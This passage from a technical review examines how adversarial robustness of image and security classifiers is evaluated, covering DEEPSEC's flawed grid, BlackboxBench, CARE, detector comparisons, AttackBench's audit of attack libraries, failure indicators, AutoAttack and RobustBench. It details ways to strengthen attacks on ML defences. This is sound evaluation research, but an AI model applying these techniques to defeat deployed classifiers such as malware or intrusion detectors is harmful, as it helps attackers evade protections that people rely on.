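DEEPSEC's average also mixes attacks with different norms, so it does not reflect how any real attacker behaves. Carlini explains that "60 per cent robustness" would mean that an attacker fails 60 per cent of the time after picking a norm at random, with a 50 per cent chance of ℓ∞, 45 per cent of ℓ2 and 5 per cent of ℓ0, and then picking one of that norm's attacks at random.

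DEEPSEC's conclusion about combined defences shows why the choice of summary matters. If a combination leaves the average unchanged but raises the lower bound, a table of averages hides a benefit that a security engineer might well want. However, the attacks were computed without any of the defences, so the grid can't show whether that benefit would remain if an attack targeted the combination itself.

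### Budgets and unequal samples

Some of DEEPSEC's perturbation budgets were too large to be meaningful. On CIFAR-10 it used ε = 0.1 and 0.2 under ℓ∞, about three and six times the usual 8/255. Other tests went up to 0.5 and 0.6. With 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a plain grey square. With 0.6, an attacker can set every colour value anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. That is enough to replace the picture with a faint version of a different one, in which case a classifier hasn't made a mistake by changing its answer.

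Carlini also objects that DEEPSEC tested defences outside the conditions they were designed for. PGD training on CIFAR-10 is claimed to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031, but the grid includes ℓ0 attacks on it. Such a test can be useful, since real attackers don't keep to a defence's stated limits. But the table has to make clear which cells test a defence within those limits and which go beyond them.

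DEEPSEC's success rates can also rank attacks in the wrong order, because it tested defences only on examples that had already fooled the undefended model. Against PGD training, a one-step attack that aims for the least likely class had a success rate of 39 per cent, while its stronger, iterative version had 16.3 per cent. But the first figure comes from 134 images and the second from all 1,000, so the one-step attack fooled the defended model on about 52 images and the iterative one on 163.

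Readers can catch some of these errors without running any code, because an attacker with more freedom should never do worse. Every perturbation within 0.2 is also within 0.6, yet DEEPSEC's MNIST results show attacks succeeding less often at 0.6. When a grid breaks this rule, either the attack or the researchers' selection of images is flawed.

### What happened to DEEPSEC

The owner of DEEPSEC's code repository replied in the project's public discussion to Carlini's criticism of the PGD training. But neither the repository's instructions nor the project page corrects the published results. The instructions include an undated note that Ling and colleagues had restructured all the code "for better readability and adaptability", with no mention of mistakes in the attacks. DEEPSEC still offers "Version 0.0" for download.

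According to Ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC*, a page of data about the repository from August 2024, the last change was made on 21 May 2019, four days after the critique, and 15 issues were open. That change may have been a fix, but rerunning the whole grid and publishing new tables would have been a much larger job, and there is no sign that anyone did it.

Carlini recommended that nobody use DEEPSEC to evaluate defences until someone had confirmed that the rest of its code was correct. That advice still seems right. DEEPSEC's results are useful as an example of how such a project can go wrong, but not for ranking defences.

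### BlackboxBench

BlackboxBench compares attacks instead of defences, and a grid suits that comparison much better. A query attack adapts to each model under test by querying it during the attack. A transfer attack is supposed to be computed without using the target, so reusing its examples on several models is a fair way to test it, although this was the wrong way to test DEEPSEC's defences.

Zheng and colleagues ran 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks, all published between 2017 and 2023, on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The models they attacked include the convolutional networks ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Some of the defences act during training and others when the model receives an image. The project reports 14,950 evaluations, or about 250 per attack. Each evaluation runs one attack on one model with one group of settings.

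BlackboxBench breaks each attack into interchangeable parts. A query attack has a starting point, a query, a rule for generating the next perturbation and a rule for accepting or rejecting it. A transfer attack has separate steps for altering the image, computing the gradient and turning the gradient into a direction. Published attacks usually differ in several parts at once, but BlackboxBench lets a researcher replace only one part and see what difference it makes.

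These attacks came out on top:

| Type of attack | Leading method |
|---|---|
| Decision-based | CISA |
| Score-based | MCG |
| Transfer, untargeted | SIA |
| Transfer, targeted | Bayesian Attack |

MCG's rank needs careful interpretation because the attack uses a substitute model as well as the target's scores. Suya and colleagues' experiment with the Square Attack showed how many queries a few substitutes can save. A leaderboard that ranks attacks with and without substitutes together therefore partly measures the attackers' access to substitute models.

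Looking for reasons behind their results, Zheng and colleagues found that images far from the model's decision boundary took more queries to attack. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 withstood query attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, which the researchers attribute to smoother decision boundaries. This is plausible, but the networks also differ in age and probably in training methods. To isolate the effect of smoothness, someone would have to vary it while keeping the rest of the network the same.

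Adversarial examples transferred better between models trained in the same way. Zheng and colleagues explain this by the models' shared sensitivity to certain frequencies, meaning fine or coarse patterns in the image. If a transfer attack on an adversarially trained model uses only substitutes with ordinary training, the model may therefore look robust mainly because the substitutes were unsuitable. DEEPSEC used only undefended models to generate its examples.

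Transfer attacks that try to alter meaningful features of the image generally needed larger perturbations to do well, while score-based attacks with a substitute model needed few queries and only small perturbations. A leaderboard that uses a single perturbation budget ε can therefore favour one family of attacks.

### CARE

Images are easy to test in a grid because nearly any small change to the pixels gives another valid image. Malware is harder because an attacker who alters a malicious program to get it past a classifier still needs the program to run and do its damage.

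The platform in *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) covers 12 classifiers that look for malware, network intrusions or spam. The paper calls them "detectors", but they look for malicious activity, not adversarial perturbations. Two of the five datasets contain malware, and the other three cover network intrusions, encrypted malware traffic and Twitter spam.

These classifiers work on lists of features, such as statistics about network traffic. Many attacks change the features, and CARE then uses a "remapping function" to turn the result back into something that could exist. Suppose one feature is the number of packets in a connection and an attack changes it from 12 to 9.4. No connection has 9.4 packets, so the platform has to find a possible value near it, and the attack may no longer work with that value. Success rates measured without this step are likely to be too high.

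Six of the 15 attacks use gradients, such as PGD and DeepFool, and six don't, such as HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack. Gradient-free attacks matter more here than in image research because many security classifiers are decision trees, which have no useful gradient. The other three attacks combine several methods, one by averaging them, one by taking the strongest, and one by adapting the combination to the defence.

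The eight defences consist of three ways of combining models and five kinds of adversarial training. Combining every attack and defence with the 12 classifiers and five datasets would give 7,200 cells, but many make no sense; for example, gradient attacks can't run directly on a decision tree.

Zhang, Liu and Dong found that neither combining models nor existing forms of adversarial training against several attacks guaranteed more robustness. An attack that adapted to the defence easily beat simple combinations of models. This result is more pessimistic than DEEPSEC's, probably because DEEPSEC's attacks did not adapt to the defences.

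The researchers report much better results for their own defence, which trains on several attacks at once and uses an automatic search to decide how much weight to give each. It resisted both the individual attacks and the adaptive combination. But the researchers also designed the adaptive attack, which combines existing methods. An outsider might find a new method that works better than any mixture of these.

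CARE also gives "white-box" another meaning, an attacker who knows the model but not the defence. It calls an attacker who knows both "transparent-box". A defence that passes CARE's white-box test would have passed only part of what NIST means by the term.

### Comparing detectors

Grids of detectors have the same weaknesses. Kaul and colleagues compared their detector, which is based on rounding pixels to prime numbers, with several older ones. The next table gives some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, as the percentage of all images, clean and adversarial, that each detector classified correctly. Guessing would score about 50% if there were equal numbers of both. The last two rows cover all 13 attacks in the comparison.

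| Attack | Kaul and colleagues | Mahalanobis | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 97.9 | 68.9 | 82.7 | 74.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.0 | 73.6 | 86.0 | 56.7 |
| PGD | 97.8 | 91.3 | 74.4 | 81.0 |
| Square Attack | 97.6 | 89.2 | 88.5 | 44.4 |
| FGSM | 98.0 | 73.8 | 60.9 | 44.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 85.7 | 49.8 | 51.7 | 48.6 |
| Average of 13 | 96.3 | 69.1 | 67.4 | 56.3 |
| Worst of 13 | 85.7 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 44.4 |

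The ranking of the older detectors depends heavily on the attack. The Mahalanobis detector beats feature squeezing by 17 points on PGD but loses to it by 14 on AutoAttack. Their averages differ by less than two points, and in the worst case neither does better than guessing.

The worst case is less informative here than it was for Defence A because the attacks are so varied. Blurring or rotating a picture is not a small perturbation under any of the four norms, and the older detectors were mostly meant for small perturbations. All three of these detectors score about 50 on both blurring and rotation. Carlini raised the same problem with DEEPSEC, and a separate table for each kind of change would avoid it.

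A fourth older detector, MetaAdvDet, scored between 41 and 52 per cent on every attack, which is no better than guessing. Because these included the standard attacks it was built to catch, the most likely explanation is that something went wrong in the reproduction, perhaps settings that didn't suit the new data. Researchers who build a grid have a strong reason to tune their own method and much less reason to tune the others.

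The 13-attack comparison also leaves out the strongest competitor. A second comparison, with six attacks, adds BEYOND and the Multiple Perturbation Detector. It reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of adversarial images caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On the ResNet-18, Kaul and colleagues' detector scored between 0.95 and 0.98 and the Multiple Perturbation Detector between 0.89 and 0.96. On a vision transformer, the two tied at 0.95 for PGD. Kaul and colleagues' detector has a much smaller lead in these tests than the first table suggests.

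BEYOND's F1 scores on the ResNet-18 ranged from 0.57 to 0.81. The detection rates in He and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 tests correspond to F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94, assuming equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. Some of the attacks differed between the two sets of tests, but even for PGD, which was in both, the newer score is only 0.70.

No attacker in these two comparisons knew about the detectors. Kaul and colleagues ran informed attacks only against their own detector, which then classified 84 to 90 per cent of images correctly across CIFAR-10 and two collections of small black-and-white pictures. On CIFAR-10, the detector's error rate was 2 to 5 per cent under most ordinary attacks, so the informed attacks caused several times as many mistakes. Even the informed attacker didn't have the secret bits that control the rounding.

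This study didn't test the other detectors against an informed attack, so it doesn't show which of them would do best against one. BEYOND faced one in He and colleagues' own tests and did badly at 8/255. Comparing that result with Kaul and colleagues' 84 to 90 per cent would be misleading, because the two studies used different attacks, gave the attackers different knowledge and counted success differently.

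### What a grid can settle

A grid is a good way to eliminate defences but a poor way to choose the best of the rest, because a low figure is much stronger evidence than a high one. If a defence has 5 per cent robust accuracy under some attack at a sensible ε, the adversarial examples exist and anyone can check them. This holds even if the attack was oblivious or badly tuned, since a better one could only do more damage. A figure of 90 per cent may mean that the defence works, or that the attack was unsuitable, the code was faulty or the examples came from the wrong model.

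Many real attackers can't see the defence and will run a toolkit's standard attacks on a substitute model. An operator who worries mainly about these attackers could also use a grid like DEEPSEC's to compare defences, provided that the code was correct and the substitute models were realistic.

Running every attack directly on every defended model would greatly improve a grid, though it would require generating all 208 sets of examples. It would show whether gradients from the defended model are enough to break it. But the attacks would still be the ones already in the toolkit, with much the same settings in every column. An attack designed for one defence may need a new loss function, or a way around a step that has no gradient, and somebody has to study each defence separately to work out which.

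## Audits of attack code: the same attack in different libraries

Carlini found DEEPSEC's faulty attacks by comparing their success rates with those of other implementations. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* and *Foolbox* (2017), which introduced the library of that name, had already offered reference implementations as the remedy for such faults. Several libraries now have their own reference implementations, which can give very different results for the same attack.

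### How AttackBench tests an attack

To measure these differences, Cinà and colleagues collected versions of 20 gradient-based attacks from six libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, ART, TorchAttacks and DeepRobust. They added the inventors' code where they could get it. This gave 102 implementations, counting each version once for every norm it supports.

They ran all 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models, using the whole test set. One model is undefended, and the other four use a certified defence, a defence that obscures its gradients and two kinds of adversarial training. On ImageNet they used 5,000 images, one undefended model and three adversarially trained ones, and left out some of the weaker implementations. That makes 510 runs on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet, a total of 650, although the paper reports 815.

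Each attack gets at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A wrapper around the model counts the passes. Once an image reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack's code keeps running but makes no more progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found.

Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD need an extra search for the smallest ε that works. For ℓ∞, the search starts at 1/255, doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success, then narrows the range. It tries ten values of ε, which leaves about 200 passes for each. The audit keeps the attacks' default settings, except for the number of steps, which it adjusts where necessary to fit the cap.

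### The optimality score

For each image, the audit takes the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found. Together these distances give a "best" robustness curve, which reaches zero at a budget called ε₀. An attack's optimality score on one model is

ξ = (ρ·ε₀ − S) ÷ (ρ·ε₀ − S*),

where ρ is the model's clean accuracy, S is the area under the attack's robustness curve from 0 to ε₀, and S* is the area under the best curve. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 1. One that breaks nothing within ε₀ scores 0.

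Here is the calculation for two attacks on four images, all of which the model classifies correctly without an attack:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Image 2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Image 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Image 4 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Area under the curve up to 0.07 | 0.045 | 0.0475 | 0.04 |
| Optimality score | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1 |

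The best curve reaches zero at 0.07, so ε₀ is 0.07. The area is the average distance, with distances above 0.07 counted as 0.07. For attack A, the score is (0.07 − 0.045) ÷ (0.07 − 0.04), or 0.83.

Attacks A and B have the same average distance, 0.0475. Attack A scores higher only because its 0.08 on image 4 counts as 0.07. A single difficult image can also change the scores a lot. If a fifth image needed a perturbation of 1.0 under both attacks, ε₀ would rise to 1.0 and both would score 0.99.

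The scores also depend on which attacks are in the comparison. If a new attack broke image 1 at 0.01, attack A would fall to 0.77 and attack B to 0.69, although neither had changed. The scores cannot reveal an adversarial example that every tested attack missed.

An attack's overall score is its average over the models. These attacks came first, with scores in per cent:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
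|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | σ-zero, 99.8 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | Auto-PGD, 98.0 |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9 | DDN, 98.6 |
| ℓ∞ | targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6 | targeted Auto-PGD, 99.2 |

No attack scored 100 per cent, which is a reason to combine several, and the scores can help in choosing which ones. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, so its size doesn't determine how far each step goes, and many reduce their step size as they run.

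One unusual model can pull down a good attack's average. AdvLib's version of FAB averages 78 per cent in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, well outside the top five. It scores only 0.6 per cent on the model that obscures its gradients, but it averages 98 per cent on the other four, which would put it third.

Some of the auditors were ranking their own work. Rony and Ben Ayed developed AdvLib, which has many of the best implementations, and members of the team invented σ-zero, DDN and FMN. The audit's code is public, so other people can check the results. Still, AdvLib's default settings may suit this kind of test better than the defaults of libraries whose developers didn't help design the test.

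### How far the libraries disagree

For the simplest attack, the libraries agree. FGSM is available in five of them for ℓ∞, and on each CIFAR-10 model all five get exactly the same score. Attacks with more settings vary much more, as the scores for two CIFAR-10 models show:

| Library | Carlini-Wagner ℓ2, undefended | Carlini-Wagner ℓ2, adversarially trained | PGD ℓ∞, undefended | PGD ℓ∞, adversarially trained |
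|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0 | 94.4 | 96.9 | 95.9 |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 94.4 | 95.4 | 94.6 |
| CleverHans | 95.5 | 95.5 | – | – |
| ART | 84.8 | 68.8 | 77.4 | 96.8 |
| TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 84.4 | 88.6 | 97.8 |
| DeepRobust | – | – | 86.0 | 97.9 |

Gaps of 20 or 30 points are unlikely to be due to chance. *RobustBench* reports that AutoAttack gave very similar results with different random seeds, and that different versions of PyTorch and its image library changed clean accuracy by at most 0.16 points on 5,000 images.

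The ranking of the libraries depends on the model. ART's PGD is the weakest on the undefended model but slightly better than AdvLib's on the adversarially trained one. The default step size may explain this. An undefended model can be fooled at a very small ε, where too large a step makes PGD jump from one edge of the perturbation budget to the other.

The largest gaps that Cinà and colleagues discuss concern Auto-PGD:

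| Data and norm | Higher score | Lower score | Difference in defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | original code, 90.9 | ART, 25.6 | one run in the original, five restarts in ART |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | original code, 97.5 | ART, 77.5 | the same |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | AdvLib, 95.9 | original code, 36.2 | DLR loss in AdvLib, cross-entropy in the original |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib, 97.0 | original code, 39.1 | the same |

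Restarts use up passes that the search needs for other values of ε. In the worst case, five full restarts take 1,000 passes, so the budget runs out after two values. The search would then stop at 2/255 and never try 8/255 on an image that needs it.

The ℓ∞ results fit this explanation. On the undefended model, where small values of ε are enough, ART's version scored 93.2 per cent and the original 99.0. On the adversarially trained model in the table of libraries, ART's version scored 63.5 per cent and the original 98.4. ART's version used about 1,850 passes per image on the adversarially trained model, close to the cap, and failed on 11 per cent of the images even with no limit on ε.

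The explanation is less convincing in ℓ1, where ART's version used about 1,180 passes on average, well below the cap and fewer than the original code's 1,530. The two versions may also be different algorithms, because the 90.9 per cent is for APGD-ℓ1, a later variant made for that norm, while the audit lists ART's version as ordinary Auto-PGD.

The loss is also a doubtful explanation for the ImageNet gap. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, the original code did slightly better than AdvLib despite the same difference in losses, so cross-entropy seems unlikely to have lowered the score by 58 points on ImageNet. The audit's summary table also lists the two versions as giving similar results on ImageNet in ℓ2, so the 36.2 per cent may be a mistake.

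### Bad code or different settings

Good code can score low in this audit if its default settings suit a different kind of test. Five restarts, for example, are a reasonable default for testing a model at one ε with no cap on computation, because they make a stronger test than a single run of the same code, but they put the attack at a disadvantage under AttackBench's rules.

TorchAttacks' version of Carlini-Wagner stopped after about 200 steps on the undefended model. It used only 400 of the 2,000 passes it was allowed, so the cap did not limit it. The attack is therefore weak at its default settings, with or without AttackBench, though allowing more steps might fix this.

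The code can also differ in how it computes gradients. Some versions of FAB and Carlini-Wagner compute the gradients of two logits separately and subtract them, instead of computing the gradient of the difference. Each step then takes three passes through the model instead of two, so a cap of 2,000 passes allows about 670 steps instead of 1,000. Both methods give the same direction, so the slower version should do as well if it is allowed enough passes.

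Because the audit kept the default settings, it can't fully separate these causes. A researcher can separate them by giving two versions the same loss, starting points, step sizes and number of steps. If the distances still differ, there is a difference in the code. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise checking an implementation before using it to evaluate a model. They cite restarts and the choice of loss as small details with large effects.

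The scores also don't measure the error in a published robust accuracy. They average over all budgets up to ε₀, so two versions with very different scores might still give similar results at 8/255. According to the AttackBench website, faulty implementations might have inflated published results, but measuring the inflation would require retesting those defences.

Cinà and colleagues tested only untargeted, gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, so their audit does not show whether HopSkipJump or the Square Attack differs between libraries.

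### Crashes and silent failures

Cinà and colleagues count five programming errors and describe three that cause crashes:

- The original code for BB, a minimum-norm attack by Brendel and others, crashes if any image in the batch is not misclassified after the attack chooses its starting points.
- TorchAttacks' DeepFool crashes in batches when an image's label equals the number of classes.
- Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN crashes in the projection step.

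TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD failed without crashing, so a researcher could miss the failure. When the audit ran it on batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images, it made one forward pass and no backward pass, so it never computed a gradient. With one image at a time, it scored 98.5 per cent in ℓ∞, about the same as the original code. Either the TorchAttacks code can't handle batches or it conflicts with the audit's wrapper.

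The audit also seems to have scored the failed runs wrongly. On the undefended model, the success rate was 5.2 per cent, which probably counts only the images the model already misclassified. The optimality score for that result should be 0 by definition, but the audit lists 66 per cent. Some other scores for attacks with very low success rates may also be wrong.

Returning the last image instead of the best one is more common, and it doesn't show up in the scores. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found it in the PGD code of Foolbox 3.3.3, CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0 and TorchAttacks 3.2.6.

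The one-pixel model from the section on white-box attacks shows how this can hide a success. Its label flips only when the pixel rises by between 0.03 and 0.05. With a step size of 0.035, PGD moves to 0.035, which is adversarial, then to 0.07, which isn't, and then back. After an even number of steps it reports a failure, although half the images it tried were adversarial.

AttackBench's wrapper saves the best image found during the attack, which corrects for the library function's failure to return it before the score is computed. Someone who calls the function directly may therefore get a weaker attack than the ranking suggests. Later versions may have fixed the problem, and anyone can check by testing the image from every step of the attack.

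### Debugging a single run

An audit can help a researcher choose an implementation, but the attack may still fail on a particular model. Pintor and colleagues propose six indicators that a researcher can compute during a run:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | replace the faulty step with a simple approximation in the backward pass |
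| Unstable predictions | the loss changes by an average of 10% or more at 100 random points very close to the image | average the loss over many random copies |
| Silent success | the last image fails but an earlier one fooled the model | return the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | at least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss came in the last 10 steps | more steps or a larger step size |
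| Transfer failure | the example fools the model that the attack used but not the defended one | include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | the attack fails even with no limit on ε | change the loss |

Suppose an attack lowers its loss from 2.3 to 0.3 in 50 steps, and the last ten steps account for 0.1 of that fall, or 5 per cent. The attack was still improving when it stopped, so it needs more steps.

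The order of the checks saves computation. The researcher first checks the gradients and the stability of the loss on about ten images, because a fault in either would make attacking thousands pointless. After the full run, the researcher checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If none of these checks finds a fault and the attack still fails, the researcher runs it again without a limit on ε.

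Pintor and colleagues applied this to seven defences, using 100 images for each:

| Defence | Robust accuracy in the original test | After the fixes | Lowest under Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | 67% | 9% | 28% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% | 12% |
| An ensemble trained to be diverse | 48% | 0% | 0% |
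| A detector that checks how predictions change near the image | 77% | 1% | 3% |
| JPEG compression with a layer that distorts the output | 74% | 1% | 51% |
| Deep Neural Rejection, which adds a "reject" class | 75% | 3% | 2% |

Some of the faults were simple. The original test of the ensemble used ten PGD steps of 0.003 with an ε of 0.031, so an attack starting from the unaltered image could change each pixel by at most 0.030, just short of the limit. With 100 steps, the attack succeeded on every image. PGD also discarded successful adversarial examples for 23 per cent of the images on k-Winners-Take-All and 33 per cent on the random transformations.

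Auto-PGD alone would have exposed four of the seven defences. It did much worse than the repaired attacks on JPEG compression, which has no usable gradient, and on the two defences with a noisy loss. The indicators help most in such cases, because they suggest what to change. But the fixes for transfer failure and unconstrained failure are hard to automate, because someone has to write a loss to suit each defence.

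This is a fairly easy test of the indicators, because Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences that other researchers had already broken, so they knew there were faults to find. The exception is Deep Neural Rejection, and they say they were the first to show its weakness. The indicators also correctly did not trigger in tests of an undefended model and an ordinary adversarially trained one.

The results for six other published defences are harder to interpret. Auto-PGD triggered the unconstrained-failure indicator on all six, and Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable. An attack that fails even when it can change an image without limit certainly has a problem. But a single failure among ten images is enough to trigger the indicator, and it doesn't show how much a better attack would lower robust accuracy at 8/255.

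AttackBench contradicts one of these six results. Pintor and colleagues' unlimited attacks failed on all ten images against a defence by Stutz and colleagues, but in AttackBench the original Auto-PGD code succeeded on every image against a model with the same defence. The defence can reject images when the model is unsure of the label, and perhaps only one of the two tests included that step.

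## Standard test suites and leaderboards

"Auto-PGD" can give very different results in two libraries if they use different losses or numbers of restarts. A standard test suite avoids this by fixing the attacks, their order and their settings. AutoAttack is the usual suite for image classifiers, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as widely considered the most reliable test.

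### AutoAttack's four attacks

AutoAttack runs its attacks in this order:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one run of 100 iterations.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, in 100 iterations for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. Targeted FAB, with the same nine classes and 100 iterations each.
4. The Square Attack, in one run of up to 5,000 queries.

Once an attack breaks an image, the later attacks skip it. Robust accuracy is the share of images that survive all four.

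A strong defence therefore takes much longer to test than a weak one. Scionis and colleagues found that AutoAttack used an average of 192 passes per image on a model that failed on every image, and 6,691 on one with 67.8 per cent robust accuracy. These counts imply about 9,800 passes for an image that withstands every attack, and the two Auto-PGD stages account for only about 2,000 of them.

The user chooses the norm and ε but has no attack settings to tune. Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, leaving only the number of iterations, which Croce and Hein set at 100. They also fixed the settings for FAB and the Square Attack, using the same values for every model and dataset.

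For models that add randomness to their predictions, Croce and Hein used a different version of AutoAttack. It averages 20 gradients at each Auto-PGD step because a single gradient may be misleading. Its Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps the attack on average over 20 predictions. This version leaves out FAB because FAB's examples lie too close to the decision boundary.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

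Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. All nine tests of randomised defences also gave lower figures than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

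These five models show why the suite has four attacks. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent, under ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

| Model | Original claim | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
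| Chan, CIFAR-10 | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

FAB did not lower the k-Winners-Take-All model's accuracy from its clean value of 79.28 per cent, while the Square Attack lowered it more than any gradient attack did. On Wang and Zhang's model, the attacks succeeded on partly different images, so combining them brought accuracy more than two points lower than the best single attack did. Targeted Auto-PGD was the most dependable attack, coming within 12 points of the best attack on every model.

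AutoAttack also changed the ranking of the defences. Zhang and Xu's model had the highest claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, 68.7 per cent. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 36.45 per cent, below the 44.04 per cent of the older model by Mądry and colleagues.

AutoAttack's figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy. Pintor and colleagues' repaired attack left a k-Winners-Take-All model with 9 per cent robust accuracy on 100 images, compared with 18.50 per cent under AutoAttack, although the two tests may have used different networks. AutoAttack left 93.96 per cent for one MNIST model whose robust accuracy is proven to be at least 93.32 per cent, so it overstated that model's robustness by at most 0.64 points.

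The 49 models are not a random sample of published defences, because some researchers didn't reply to Croce and Hein's requests or couldn't supply a model or code.

### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It also distributes many of the models, so other researchers can download and retest them. *RobustBench* excludes three kinds of defence:

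- models whose gradients with respect to the input are generally zero
- models that use randomness when they make a prediction
- models that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction, for example by searching for a cleaner version of the image first

All three can make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust. An attack designed for a specific defence might still succeed, but such attacks take a lot of time and differ between defences. RobustBench argues that restricting which models are allowed usually makes it possible to estimate robustness accurately without these tailored attacks.

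RobustBench's rules also exclude some good defences, such as randomised smoothing, which comes with a proof of robustness but uses random noise. A model with proven robustness can enter if it meets the rules, and RobustBench has listed at least one.

The leaderboard also accepts results from stronger attacks. In November 2020, the RobustBench website showed the original paper's figure for five CIFAR-10 models because it was 0.01 to 0.06 points lower than AutoAttack's. This suggests that AutoAttack was already close to the best known attacks on these models, but the lower figures came from the defences' own developers, who had little reason to look for a much worse result.

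Most detectors don't fit RobustBench's format. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are defined for models that label every image, whereas a detector can reject some. To rank detectors, RobustBench would need to report false alarms and set a rule for whether rejecting an adversarial image counts as a success. AutoAttack would need to change too, because it stops when the label is wrong, even if a detector would have flagged the image.

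Standard AutoAttack gives no credit for rejecting an image, which matters for defences that can do so, such as the one by Stutz and colleagues. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, that defence had a robust accuracy of 0.0 per cent under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. This figure describes the classifier alone and doesn't measure how well the system works when it can reject images.

### The leading models in 2026

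According to Wang, the leading models in June 2026 were a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and a Swin-L by Xu and colleagues on ImageNet. Wang retested both with a shortened version of AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026), a July comparison of robust and ordinary models, gives a higher figure for another ImageNet model, MeanSparse Swin-L. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the features of an already trained model.

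| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Date | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | June 2026 | 93.7% | 74.1% (shortened test) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Xu, Swin-L | June 2026 | 78.5% | 58.3% (shortened test) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse, Swin-L | July 2026 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Wang's figures are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, so Bartoldson and colleagues' official score is probably about 73.6 per cent. The ImageNet leader is less certain, because Wang's ranking may predate the MeanSparse entry. *VanillaBench* also reports robust accuracies of up to 64 per cent, so another model may be ahead of both.

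In November 2020, the best CIFAR-10 model had 91.10 per cent clean accuracy and 65.87 per cent robust accuracy. The record for robust accuracy has risen by about eight points in under six years, but this has taken a lot of computation. Wang estimates that training Bartoldson and colleagues' model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

Ranking by robust accuracy also hides the loss of clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* compares robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and finds that every robust model has lower clean accuracy than its ordinary counterpart. Where the architectures correspond directly, the gap is 4.8 to 7.8 points.

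A higher figure reported outside the leaderboard isn't necessarily a new record. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network of coupled oscillators with no adversarial training. Because the network starts from a random state, they tested it with the randomised version of AutoAttack, and RobustBench's rules would exclude it. Habibi and colleagues treat the leaderboard figures only as context.

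### What a shortened test changes

Wang saved computation by running AutoAttack on a quarter of the CIFAR test images, with 40 steps instead of 100 and without FAB. Wang reports that the resulting scores are about 0.5 per cent higher than the leaderboard's.

Leaving out FAB probably makes little difference for ordinary adversarially trained models. On Carmon and colleagues' model in the table above, the full suite lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points more than targeted Auto-PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that, on its models, FAB and the Square Attack found nothing that Auto-PGD had missed. But someone testing a new defence doesn't know in advance whether it will behave like these models or like Wang and Zhang's, where FAB was the best single attack.

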